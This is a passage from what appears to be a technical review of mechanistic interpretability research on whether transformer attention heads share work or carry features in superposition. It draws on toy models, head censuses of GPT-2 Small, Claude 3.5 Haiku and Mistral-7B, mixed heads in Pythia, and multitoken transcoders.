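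Trained models split the work less neatly than this. According to the July note, they divide the skip-trigrams between the two heads. But the team was no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best name for what they had found, at least in the strict sense that treats features as directions in activation space.

The May argument for superposition was that there were more skip-trigrams than heads. That count matters only if skip-trigrams are the units the model works with. The July algorithm has two tasks, predicting and cancelling, and two heads to do them. A computation may seem spread across heads only because nobody has worked out how it works yet.

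Gated attention blocks, also proposed in 2023, are an attempt to undo this kind of sharing. Their designers first trained a one-layer model with four heads on five OV-incoherent rules. Four of the rules were each in a single head, meaning the model still predicted correctly when the designers switched off any combination of the other heads. The fifth rule was spread over all four heads.

The designers then trained a replacement layer with eight heads to reproduce the original layer's outputs. For every pair of destination and source, each new head has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention weight. A penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same pair. After training, each rule was in a single head.

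This describes the layer's behaviour more cleanly, but with eight heads for five rules such a description was always possible, so it isn't evidence that the original model treated the five rules as separate units. The designers didn't work out how the original heads followed the rules, and those heads did not seem to attend fully to the shared token.

### Answers that depend on two source tokens

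Greenspan and Wynroe, whose work Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) cites as a related investigation, kept the destination token fixed and made the answer depend on two source tokens. Each sequence contains two signal tokens from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, among noise tokens from 5 to 11. The sequence ends in 0, where the model must output one of ten labels, one for each unordered pair. No single skip-trigram can determine the answer, because an earlier 3 and a final 0, for example, are consistent with four labels.

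The main model has one attention layer, no MLP, and two heads of five dimensions each. It got every pair right, and its two heads learned opposite orders of priority. The first attends to 2 if present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second attends to 1 first, then 4, then 3, then 2. So when the two signal tokens differ, each head puts nearly all its attention weight on a different one.

The token a head attends to also gives information about the tokens it doesn't attend to. If the first head attends to 3, the sequence can't contain a 2, because the head would have attended to that instead. So W_OV can omit the label for "2 and 3" from its output for token 3. The table lists the labels each head would support if it used this information fully, where 34 means the pair of 3 and 4.

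| Token attended to | Labels the first head supports | Labels the second head supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| 2 | 12, 22, 23, 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 13, 33, 34 | 23, 33 |
| 4 | 14, 44 | 24, 34, 44 |

For a sequence with a 3 and a 4, the first head attends to 3 and supports 13, 33 and 34. The second attends to 4 and supports 24, 34 and 44. Only 34 gets support from both. The same holds for all ten pairs, although the trained heads follow the scheme less neatly than the table shows.

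So a one-hot head can convey information about several positions at once. The vector it moves comes from one position, but the whole text determines which one. Diffuse attention would weaken this effect. If the first head attended to both 2 and 3 whenever both were present, W_OV would have to write the same vector from 3 whether or not 2 was present, and it could no longer leave out label 23.

Greenspan and Wynroe sometimes found a different solution, in which both heads split their attention over the same signal tokens in different proportions. They saw it only when the heads had fewer than three dimensions, and found it much harder to interpret. Even two heads of one dimension each could solve the task perfectly.

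A head with one dimension can write only one number, along a fixed direction. With one-hot attention to the signal tokens, that number has four possible values, one for each token. Splitting the attention allows values in between, which may be why the split patterns appeared when dimensions were scarce. Greenspan and Wynroe also suspected a bottleneck, but they describe their analysis as far from exhaustive. They didn't vary how often or how much each signal token mattered, so we can learn little from the model about how rare a feature must be before heads start to share it.

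### One diffuse head would have been enough

A commenter objected that this task doesn't need two heads at all. One head can attend equally to both signal tokens and ignore everything else. From each token it adds 3 to the label for that token's double and 2 to the other three labels that include the token. After averaging, a sequence with a 3 and a 4 gives

- label 34: ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 = 2
- labels 33 and 44: ½ · 3 = 1.5
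- labels 13, 14, 23 and 24: ½ · 2 = 1

and the right label wins. If both tokens are 3, label 33 gets 3 and the next best gets 2. Larger weights in W_OV widen the margins.

The attention doesn't have to be split very evenly between the two tokens. If one token has a share a of the attention, its double gets 3a while the right label stays at 2, so the answer is correct as long as neither token gets more than two thirds of the attention. The two attention scores can therefore differ by up to about 0.69.

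Greenspan and Wynroe themselves noticed that one head is enough if it has at least four dimensions, because the four signal tokens can then be orthogonal. Each head in their main model had five, so the number of heads was never a bottleneck. The commenter concluded that each head represents roughly half a feature, whereas superposition would require more than one per head.

Wynroe conceded most of this. He no longer thought that spreading a computation over several heads, with interference between them, was enough to count as "true" superposition. But he replied that with two one-dimensional heads, the simple solution isn't available and the problem is less trivial. He added that when the two heads had four or more dimensions, training still produced the reversed preferences, even though one head could have done everything by averaging.

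In this task, a head that spreads its attention over two positions can carry both tokens at once and keep them apart, but training still produced two one-hot heads. We can't tell from one toy task how general this result is. The model may have used two heads only because the second was available.

### Five attentional features in two heads

The January 2024 note from Anthropic describes a model limited by its number of heads. The team made up five "true" attentional features, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and trained a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined output. The OV circuits were random but fixed. For each sample, the team drew new random patterns and filled the residual stream at several positions with random numbers. Most entries of the patterns and OV circuits were zero. The target was the sum of the five features' outputs, passed through a ReLU.

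The model learns nothing except a mixing matrix M with two rows and five columns. Column i contains the strength of attentional feature i in each of the two heads. Write Aᵢ for the pattern of feature i and Vᵢ for its OV circuit. The model uses the same weights to mix both:

pattern of head k = Σᵢ Mₖᵢ · Aᵢ

OV circuit of head k = Σⱼ Mₖⱼ · Vⱼ

Each head multiplies its pattern by its OV circuit, so every pattern meets every OV circuit. Adding up the two heads gives

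output(t) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (MᵀM)ᵢⱼ · [ Σₛ Aᵢ(t,s) · Vⱼ · x(s) ]

where (MᵀM)ᵢⱼ = M₁ᵢM₁ⱼ + M₂ᵢM₂ⱼ is the dot product of columns i and j.

The target needs only the five terms with i = j, each with a coefficient of 1. The other 20 terms are crosstalk, in which the pattern of one feature moves content through the OV circuit of another. Eliminating them all would require MᵀM to be the 5-by-5 identity matrix, but its rank can't exceed 2 because the columns of M are five directions in a two-dimensional space, with one dimension per head.

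When the team plotted the five columns as points, the geometry strongly reminded them of the regular shapes in *Toy Models of Superposition*. As an illustration, if the columns had length one and formed a regular pentagon, neighbouring columns would have a dot product of 0.31 and the others −0.81. The squares of all the off-diagonal entries would then add up to 7.5, the minimum for five directions in two dimensions under the bound from Shi and colleagues' survey.

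Those are large overlaps, and without the ReLU they would not help the model. If all 25 terms are uncorrelated and equally large, no choice of M without the ReLU can reproduce more than 40% of the target's variance, and the model can reach 40% by giving each head one feature and dropping the other three. The ReLU makes overlaps useful by removing negative crosstalk when it is the only term in an output dimension, though it can't correct crosstalk that is added to a wanted term.

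How often that happens depends on sparsity. Suppose each pattern is nonzero at a given destination with probability p, and each OV circuit writes to a given output dimension with probability q, all independently. On average, the number of crosstalk terms that land on a wanted term is

4p + 4q + 12pq

The 4p comes from pairing the wanted feature's OV circuit with the four other patterns, and the 4q comes from pairing its pattern with the four other OV circuits. The remaining 12 terms involve neither the wanted feature's OV circuit nor its pattern.

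| Patterns | OV circuits | p | q | Crosstalk terms on each wanted term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | Sparse | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Sparse | Dense | 0.05 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Diffuse | Sparse | 1 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| Diffuse | Dense | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Most of the wanted terms in the first row are free of interference, but almost every one in the second overlaps with several others. This fits Anthropic's finding that dense OV circuits tended to remove the signs of superposition. The formula is symmetric in p and q, so diffuse patterns should do just as much damage, but Anthropic describes this effect only for OV circuits.

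Real attention patterns sum to one, so they are never zero. The nearest equivalent to a zero pattern is a head that attends to the first token and moves almost nothing from it. Otherwise, crosstalk depends on whether the attended positions contain anything the wrong OV circuit reads. If one position in a hundred holds something that Vⱼ reads, a one-hot pattern meant for another feature lands on such a position by accident 1% of the time. A pattern spread evenly over a hundred positions includes at least one of them 63% of the time. Averaging dilutes what Vⱼ reads from each of these positions, but it equally dilutes anything the pattern was meant to fetch from a single position.

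### Ready-made patterns

This is the clearest case of attention superposition among the toy models, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is computing scores and applying a softmax to produce the mixture. The model receives five finished patterns and only adds them up.

A softmax couldn't produce many of these mixtures. Some entries of M are negative however we rotate a regular pentagon, so the heads would need negative attention weights. If every entry were nonnegative, all five columns would lie within a quarter of a circle, and the two closest would have a dot product of at least 0.92. A real layer could reduce the crosstalk by mixing its OV circuits with different weights, which may be negative, but one softmax would still have to produce each pattern. Even for an all-positive mixture, each head's W_QK would have to store the conditions for all five patterns and keep the scores accurate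 enough for the right split.

So the experiment shows that two heads can share five attentional features if something other than their QK circuits supplies the attention patterns. It leaves open whether QK circuits can supply them. The multitoken transcoders that Jermyn and colleagues apply to language models mix existing patterns in the same linear way, so they leave the same question open.

### Independent computations that share heads

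Heads may also share work when there are enough of them for each task to have its own. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on sequences where the researchers know exactly what the model has to compute. Several independent hidden processes, called factors, together generate the tokens. To predict the next token well, a model has to keep a running estimate of each factor's state.

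*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) examines how models store such estimates. With five factors of three states each, a single estimate over all 243 combinations would take 242 dimensions. Five separate estimates take only ten, two per factor, and lose no information if the factors are independent. The trained models put each factor in its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly orthogonal to the others, even when the residual stream had plenty of unused capacity.

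A factor may not have its own heads, and the reason depends on how a head tracks one factor. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on a single process with three hidden states. The head's attention depended on how far back a token was, and hardly at all on which token it was. A token n places back got a weight proportional to 0.55ⁿ.

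The number 0.55 comes from how quickly the hidden state changes, since older tokens carry less information about the current state. The head moves one of three vectors from each token. These vectors point to the corners of a triangle, and their weighted sum is a rough estimate of the state. An MLP then turns this estimate into a representation that closely matches the correct one. In a long text, weights that fall off as 0.55ⁿ give about 3.4 effective positions by the inverse sum of squares. The head is therefore somewhat diffuse, which it has to be to combine evidence from several tokens.

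One head can also serve a second, independent factor if that factor's influence fades at the same rate as the first's. Both factors use the same attention pattern, and W_OV sends each factor's content to its own subspace. The head then does two jobs at every destination, with diffuse attention and no interference.

If one factor needs weights that fall off as 0.7ⁿ and the other needs 0.3ⁿ, two heads can take one factor each. They can also divide the work differently. Call the two needed patterns G and H, each scaled to sum to one, and suppose the heads have the patterns

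A₁ = ¾G + ¼H

A₂ = ¼G + ¾H

Both are legitimate attention patterns. The model can recover what it needs from them, because

G = 1.5 · A₁ − 0.5 · A₂

H = 1.5 · A₂ − 0.5 · A₁

The first head's W_OV therefore multiplies the first factor's content by 1.5 and the second factor's by −0.5, and the second head's does the reverse. Attention weights can't be negative, but W_OV can flip the sign of the content it moves. The outputs of the two heads add up to exactly what two specialized heads would have produced.

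Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, so infinitely many ways of dividing the work among the heads give the same training loss. In the trained models, some heads specialized in one factor, some combined with others to serve one factor, and some contributed to several. The outcome depended on how the factors' influence fades, the number of heads, and the course of training.

Sharing a head between factors can reduce the number of heads a model needs. Some processes tend to leave their current state, which makes a token's influence alternate in sign with distance, for instance as (−0.3)ⁿ. Piotrowski and colleagues show that several heads together can produce such alternating weights, which a single softmax can't. A model with one factor at 0.7 and another at −0.3 needs only two heads in principle, rather than one for the first factor and two more for the positive and negative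 parts of the second. One head's weights can be proportional to 0.7ⁿ and the other's to 0.7ⁿ + ½ · (−0.3)ⁿ, which is positive at every distance. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the alternating part, so the first head serves both factors.

With fewer heads than that, the model has to approximate. The next table gives the best results possible with shared patterns in a long text, assuming that weights depend only on distance and each token contributes independently. The last column gives the share of each needed pattern, measured by sum of squares, that the available heads can reproduce.

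| Rates the factors need | Heads | Share of each pattern reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 93% |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 1 | 78% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 | 2 | 100%, 99.5% and 100% |

In the last row, two heads handle three factors almost perfectly, because a mixture of a slow and a fast decay looks very much like a medium one. Each factor has its own subspace, so the factors don't interfere with one another. Having too few heads makes the attention pattern slightly wrong, but the error stays small as long as the factors need similar patterns. In Anthropic's five-feature model, the patterns were random and unrelated, so the two heads couldn't benefit from such similarity.

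Any one head's pattern can be an arbitrary mixture, so individual attention maps may show nothing recognizable even when the layer as a whole does something simple. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces effective subspace attention, which combines all the heads' patterns with what their OV circuits send to one factor's subspace. In the two-head example, the effective attention for the first factor would be 1.5 · A₁ − 0.5 · A₂, which restores the clean decay of 0.7ⁿ. Researchers need to know the factor's subspace to compute this. They know it for these synthetic processes, but would have to find it first in a language model.

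## Do single heads in language models do several unrelated jobs?

With a synthetic process, researchers know which jobs exist before they look at the heads. In a language model, they have to infer the jobs from where a head attends, what it writes, and what the model gets wrong when they remove it. A head labeled on one narrow task may also behave quite differently on ordinary text.

### One head on three kinds of prompt

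*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* cites an early example, a head in a four-layer model that has attention layers but no MLPs. In 2023, Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim ran the model on 5,000 texts from its training data, a mix of web pages and code. They sorted about 5 million of the head's attention patterns, one for each destination token, and labelled a pattern only if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it.

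Most often, the head attended to a few tokens just before the destination. The next most common groups were patterns that fitted no label and patterns where the head attended to the markers that begin and end a text, which probably means it was inactive. When the destination was a line break followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of the patterns fitted no label. In many of those, the head seemed to attend to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

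To test whether these behaviours matter, the researchers wrote code-like prompts for three of them. At the one position where the behaviour occurs, they replaced the head's attention pattern with one that attends only to the start of the text.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Mean probability of the right token, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
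| Attending to a deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous few tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Replacing the pattern at other positions in the same prompts made little difference. So the model relies on this head for all three behaviours, at least on prompts built to elicit them.

In the first two templates, the destination is an indentation token, so the destination token alone doesn't determine which job the head does. The same query may give high scores to several kinds of match, and the head then attends to whichever kind the text contains. The researchers didn't work out the mechanism, but they suspect that models reuse heads for several jobs because it saves parameters.

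### A census of GPT-2 Small

Studying one head can't show how common this is, so Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, each with 64 dimensions. For each layer, they joined the heads' outputs, taken just before the output matrix, into one vector of 768 numbers and trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors.

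Each feature's direction also has 768 numbers, so one can cut it into 12 slices, one per head. The team credited head k with the share

length of slice k / sum of the lengths of all 12 slices

If one head's slice has length 6, two others have length 1 and the rest have length zero, the first head gets 75% of the credit. An even split would give each head about 8%.

One of the researchers inspected the ten features with the highest shares in each head for a common theme. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. The team used the other 130 to estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

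They checked one of the 130 without using the autoencoder. Head 10.2 had features for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses that contain seemingly random characters. The team wrote prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks. This is good evidence that 10.2 does both jobs, but the 90% figure is based mainly on reading feature lists.

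The lists have several weaknesses, including their small sample of ten features per head. If a tenth of a head's features belonged to a second job, a random draw of ten would miss that job 35% of the time. The 14 candidates may therefore include heads with more than one job, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge.

Errors in the other direction are also possible. The features come from an autoencoder that reconstructs the layer imperfectly, and people could interpret only about 80% of a random sample. Suppose every head had a single role, but each feature on its list had a 20% chance of looking unrelated. Only 11% of heads would then have all ten features related, which is close to the 14 in 144 that the team found. But 57% of heads would have one or two exceptions, and the team counted only eight such heads (under 6%). Unclear features alone therefore can't explain most of the result.

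Ranking features by share also favours those that come mostly from one head. The team found that three heads in one layer contribute to a feature that is active in questions starting with "Which" and raises the probability of a question mark. A feature split between heads like this could miss the top ten of every head involved.

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as unrelated. All ten features of head 5.10 tracked the subject of the surrounding text. The team counted the head as having several roles because some of those subjects were unrelated, but conceded that it could be called a general context head. Someone who defined roles more broadly might have counted many more than 14 heads as having a single role.

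### Heads in larger models

A cleaner example is an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined in *HeadVis* using their tool for browsing a head's behaviour across a large sample of text. Earlier work had studied this head for one job, measuring the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also does two other things. When the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from "776" to "1". When the tokenizer splits a long word such as "interpretability", the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".

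The team collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote most strongly, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors, with few outliers. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the jobs are unrelated, but they treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses because directions with high variance need not affect attention.

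The head does these different jobs on different inputs. A token can't be both a line break and the end of a year, so the head never has to do both jobs at the same destination. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the three outputs are in superposition. As a stricter test of whether the jobs are separate, they propose building three heads that each do one job and checking whether together they reproduce the original head.

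Research on conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory gives weaker evidence that heads change roles. If a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model can follow either the prompt or what it learned in training. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) labelled some heads "context heads" and others "memory heads" and proposed that the two groups have mutually exclusive roles. But *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) identified the four strongest context heads on prompts that substitute a false answer, then tested them on prompts that place the false claim in a coherent passage. Two of the four acted as memory heads on the second set. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes that such labels generalize poorly and that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model.

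That half is only two of the four heads. The labels also describe a head's effect on the answer, which can reverse even if the head does the same thing in both cases. For example, a head that copies a name would support the answer from the prompt or the one from the model's memory, depending on which name it copies.

The largest census covers the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and sorted each head's attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to the tokens two to eight back, or to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. He excluded weight on the first token and similar tokens that absorb surplus attention. The median head's most common operation accounted for 23% of the remaining weight. By this measure,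 1 head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse.

This result looks even stronger than the one for GPT-2 Small, but an operation here is defined by where a head attends, regardless of what it moves from there. Suppose a head's attention weights shrink by 10% with each step back. It would put 10% of its attention on its own token, 9% on the previous one, 42% on the tokens two to eight back, 22% on the next distance band and 17% on the one after that. Oskin's scheme would count five operations, even though they all follow from a single rule. When he merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads attended almost entirely to nearby tokens, while another 674 still mixed local attention with attention to distant tokens.

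Oskin also writes that every head "runs several operations at once", but the shares are totals over 102,400 destinations. A head that gives all its attention to one operation at each destination, but to different operations at different destinations, can have the same totals as a head that splits its attention among several operations at every destination.

It isn't clear whether heads take on more jobs as models grow. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* states that they appear to, but cites no measurement. The two censuses can't settle the question because they count different things.

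### Could several jobs be one abstract job?

A list of unrelated jobs may only mean that the observer has described the head at the wrong level. Induction is a good test of this. Literal induction matches identical tokens, but Luger and colleagues found heads in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that match more loosely. Their matches include translations, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items in the same position in two lists.

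In a poem, one of these heads attends from the last token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" hadn't appeared before, so literal induction can't explain this. When the team broke the attention score into pairs of features, a leading pair joined an "ea" sound at the end of a line with "line break after an 'ee' sound". Literal induction has the same form, with a particular token in place of the sound. As in literal induction, the OV circuit copies the attended token. In terms of features, rhyming and word repetition follow one rule, though someone who looked only at tokens might record them as two jobs.

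A second head makes the same point in a stranger way. It tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In 185 test sentences that listed five cities as belonging to a country, four correctly and one wrongly, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own 98% of the time. Yet in one real text the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unremarkable "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features onto that "a". When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A census based on tokens would probably have filed this example as noise or as a separate job. (Luger and colleagues don't claim to have explained everything this head does. Some of its examples have nothing to do with places.)

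They also returned to a head known for picking answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it helped with classifying sentiment and with dialogue between two speakers, among other things. The OV circuit copied in every case, and the QK circuit always seemed to match "content marked as relevant" with "about to produce that content". A list of features might still suggest several jobs, because different features were active in each case. The head's key matrix maps the features for relevant content close together, although they are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream. The team's best guess is that this head has one job, but they examined only a handful of examples.

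That mapping suggests a way to tell the two cases apart. For the line-width head, the evidence fits three separate jobs better than one general rule, such as attending to where the current year, word or line began. When the team ran the same check on the features for years, their nearest neighbours in the head were all about years. The team also changed the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, which the general rule doesn't predict.

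A broad description of a head is useful only if it predicts what the head does on new text, and looser descriptions are easier to fit but predict less. In GPT-2 Small, heads 5.1 and 5.5 both do induction. Kissane and colleagues took real examples where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage and changed the text so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the induction target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The label "induction" fits both heads but doesn't capture this difference. Luger and colleagues say they can't yet describe the answer-selection head precisely enough to test the description.

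Two other studies give the objection some support. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads in EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 that helped with different languages, translation problems and relations between words. The paper suggests that the outputs of these heads have some component in common, which would make them general-purpose heads rather than heads that do several unrelated jobs.

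*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads that help models tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. In a 410-million-parameter model, the heads kept working when the researchers changed the position or part of speech of the words. Heads in a 14-million-parameter model were more easily disrupted by such changes and may do simpler jobs that happen to help with this task. If this pattern holds more widely, heads in larger models might seem to have more jobs partly because each job is more general.

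So the objection probably lowers the 90% estimate for GPT-2 Small, but nobody knows by how much. It doesn't explain away the clearest cases. Copying a digit and completing a web address both involve predicting characters, but it is hard to think of a rule that covers both without also covering many tasks that head 10.2 may not do.

### Two sources at one destination

Most of this evidence concerns different jobs on different inputs. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) describe the "mixed head", the best-known case of a head that may do two things at the same destination. They gave the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model 106 prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The subject is "Michael Jordan", the relation is "plays the sport of", and the model has to answer at the last token.

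Because a head's output is a sum over source positions, one can split its direct effect on the logit of any word w by source:

effect on w from source s = A(t,s) · (u_w · W_OV · x(s))

where u_w is the direction that raises the logit of w. Adding these terms over the subject's tokens gives the subject's contribution, and the relation's contribution comes from its tokens in the same way.

Chughtai and colleagues averaged these effects over all prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject contributed more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation did, a relation head if the relation contributed more than ten times as much as the subject, and a mixed head otherwise. Among the ten heads with the largest effects on each prompt, 30% were mixed.

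| Head | Subject | Right answer | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22.15 | Michael Jordan | basketball | 0.40 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| 22.15 | Mike Trout | baseball | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| 22.15 | Tom Brady | football | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| 23.22 | The Colosseum | Italy | 0.96 | 0.30 | 1.26 |
| 26.8 | The Eiffel Tower | France | 1.82 | 0.09 | 1.90 |

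(The totals also include small effects from other tokens.)

In the first row, the relation alone would put "games", at 1.08, ahead of "basketball". Adding the subject puts "basketball" ahead, 1.43 to 1.35. The relation narrows the answer to things people play, and the subject helps determine which one. Removing the mixed heads' direct effect on the logits raised the loss by 69% to 375%, depending on the relation.

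The "mixed" category is loose. On the prompt in the last row, head 26.8 gets about 20 times as much from the subject as from the relation, but it still counts as mixed. The paper describes the boundary as "somewhat fuzzy".

A larger difficulty is that the two contributions aren't independent. Earlier heads can copy information about the subject into the relation's tokens, so the relation's contribution may include information about the subject. To test this, Chughtai and colleagues blocked every relation token except the last from attending to the subject, then checked how highly the right answer ranked in the relation's contribution. Across six heads with three prompts each, the answer's rank dropped in 11 of the 18 cases, stayed the same in 4 and rose in 3. For the Colosseum, "Italy" fell from first to 16th in head 23.22.

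The copying went further in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, where head 26.6 favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. It stopped favouring the right sport when the team blocked attention from the relation to the subject. Earlier layers had already combined information about the subject and the relation at one position, so the head didn't need to divide its attention.

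Mixed heads are fairly good evidence that a head can draw useful content from two places at once, but much weaker evidence that it can do two unrelated jobs. Head 22.15 writes words about sport from both sources through the same OV circuit. The two contributions reinforce each other, which makes this an easy case for a shared attention pattern. A head with a single job, such as "write any sport that these tokens suggest", would produce the same numbers.

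When Chughtai and colleagues tested attention heads on a more varied set of 10,000 prompts, some looked less unified. Head 21.9's strongest outputs included "tennis", "beer", "stock" and "guns". But these outputs come from many prompts, so they again suggest that the head does different jobs on different inputs.

Later work hasn't shown whether one head can do two unrelated jobs at once. Ahmad and colleagues learn a mask with one value between 0 and 1 for each singular direction of a head, and find that a few directions are enough for a given task. They don't test whether a second task uses other directions at the same destination. The tools in *HeadVis* explain one pair of tokens at a time, so Luger and colleagues haven't yet studied how several sources compete for a head's attention. To test directly for two jobs, one could find a destination where a head seems to support two unrelated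 predictions by moving information from two positions, then freeze the attention weights and delete what the head moves from one of those positions. If the head does both jobs there, only one of the predictions should get worse.

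## Are attention features spread across several heads?

Studying one head at a time can miss a feature that depends on several heads, such as the "Which" feature in GPT-2 Small. To find such features, researchers split a layer into many simpler units and check which of the original heads each unit uses. The results suggest that many units use more than one head. These results are weaker evidence for attention superposition, which also requires the layer to have more attentional features than heads.

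### A wide layer that imitates a narrow one

An early attempt by Jermyn and colleagues was the attention replacement layer. They trained a layer with many heads to produce the same outputs as a real layer with few, while a penalty kept each new head simple. Each new head would then be one attentional feature. The penalty on a head was

[ N(W_QK) · N(W_OV) ]^β, with β between ½ and 1

where N is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This form encourages separate heads for separate rules, but it doesn't break up a single broad rule. Take β = ¾ and four unrelated skip-trigrams of strength 1. In one head, both matrices have a nuclear norm of 4, so the penalty is 16^¾, or 8. Four heads with one skip-trigram each cost 1 apiece, for a total of 4.

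If an induction rule has four possible matches and four possible things to copy, and any match can go with any of the things to copy, there are 16 combinations. The penalty is again 8 for one head, but it would be 16 for separate heads covering all the combinations. The penalty therefore favours keeping induction in one head.

Some heads in the replacement layer followed specific skip-trigrams, and others seemed to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The team thought the training setup was the most likely cause and turned to simpler experiments.

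### How a multitoken transcoder works

The multitoken transcoder borrows its attention patterns from the original layer, so it doesn't have to learn where to attend. It has three parts:

1. At each source position, an encoder reads the residual stream and computes how active every feature is, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Call the activity of feature i at position s aᵢ(s).
2. Each feature has a list of numbers, its head loadings, which say how much of each original head's pattern to use. The transcoder mixes the patterns in these amounts and uses the mixture to move the feature's activity to the destination.
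3. At the destination, a decoder multiplies the activity that arrives by the feature's output direction, dᵢ, and adds up the results for all features.

If λᵢₕ is the loading of feature i on head h, the output is

output(t) = Σᵢ dᵢ · [ Σₕ λᵢₕ Σₛ Aₕ(t,s) · aᵢ(s) ]

Suppose a colour feature has an activity of 1 at "red" and 0 elsewhere. From "car", one head puts 0.6 of its attention on "red" and another puts 0.2. If the heads have loadings of 1 and 2 respectively, the activity that reaches "car" is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.

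Loadings can be negative, and Jermyn and colleagues often saw features that attend positively to the present token and negatively to the previous one. They don't know what purpose these features serve, but suggest that the features may work like edge detectors in vision. If a feature's activity over four tokens is 0, 0, 1, 1, subtracting the previous value from the present one gives 0, 0, 1, 0, which marks where the activity changed.

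The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical loadings.

### Limiting each feature to one head

To test whether features need several heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only the head with its largest loading. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the first. Its features also looked worse, because they more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated or that didn't fit the pattern of the feature's other examples. The team called these results a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

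The restriction raises the count when, for example, a feature needs content from positions a and b, and one head attends to a and another to b. The unrestricted transcoder can use one feature with equal loadings on both heads, while the restricted version needs two copies, one for each head. If a typical active feature needed patterns from two to four heads, we would expect the restriction to raise the count by a factor of two to four.

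Restricting a feature to one of two heads makes no difference if the heads have identical attention patterns, even if they move different content. A transcoder takes only the patterns from the original layer and learns its own encoder and decoder, so a feature tied to the first head could also move whatever the second head moves. The result therefore can't come from heads that are exact duplicates, or from heads that always attend to the same places but divide the content between them. The features must benefit from patterns that no single head has.

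That is still compatible with a layer that has no more attentional features than heads. In the factored-process models, two heads each had a mixture of the two patterns the model needed, and the layer recovered both patterns by subtraction. A transcoder limited to one head per feature would do badly on that layer, even though the layer has two heads and needs only two patterns.

The comparison also favours the unrestricted transcoder because it can learn any set of single-head features, along with many others, so with perfect training it could never do worse. The restricted version may also be harder to train, since a feature that settles on the wrong head early might not switch later. Training both versions on a toy layer with one independent job per head would show how much of the penalty comes from the method. Jermyn and colleagues don't report such a control.

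### From 100,000 features to a count of patterns

The layer could have fewer than 100,000 attentional features even if all 100,000 features were real. A single induction head can copy thousands of different words, and a transcoder may represent each word with its own feature because each feature can move only one direction of content. Features with the same loadings share an attention pattern, so together they may describe one attentional feature with a many-dimensional OV circuit.

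To estimate how many dimensions attentional features have, Jermyn and colleagues grouped the loading lists with k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, k. They expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams, which move one dimension, and a few large ones for induction and other copying. Instead, cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, in which larger clusters are steadily rarer, with no gap between small and large. This held as they varied k over many orders of magnitude.

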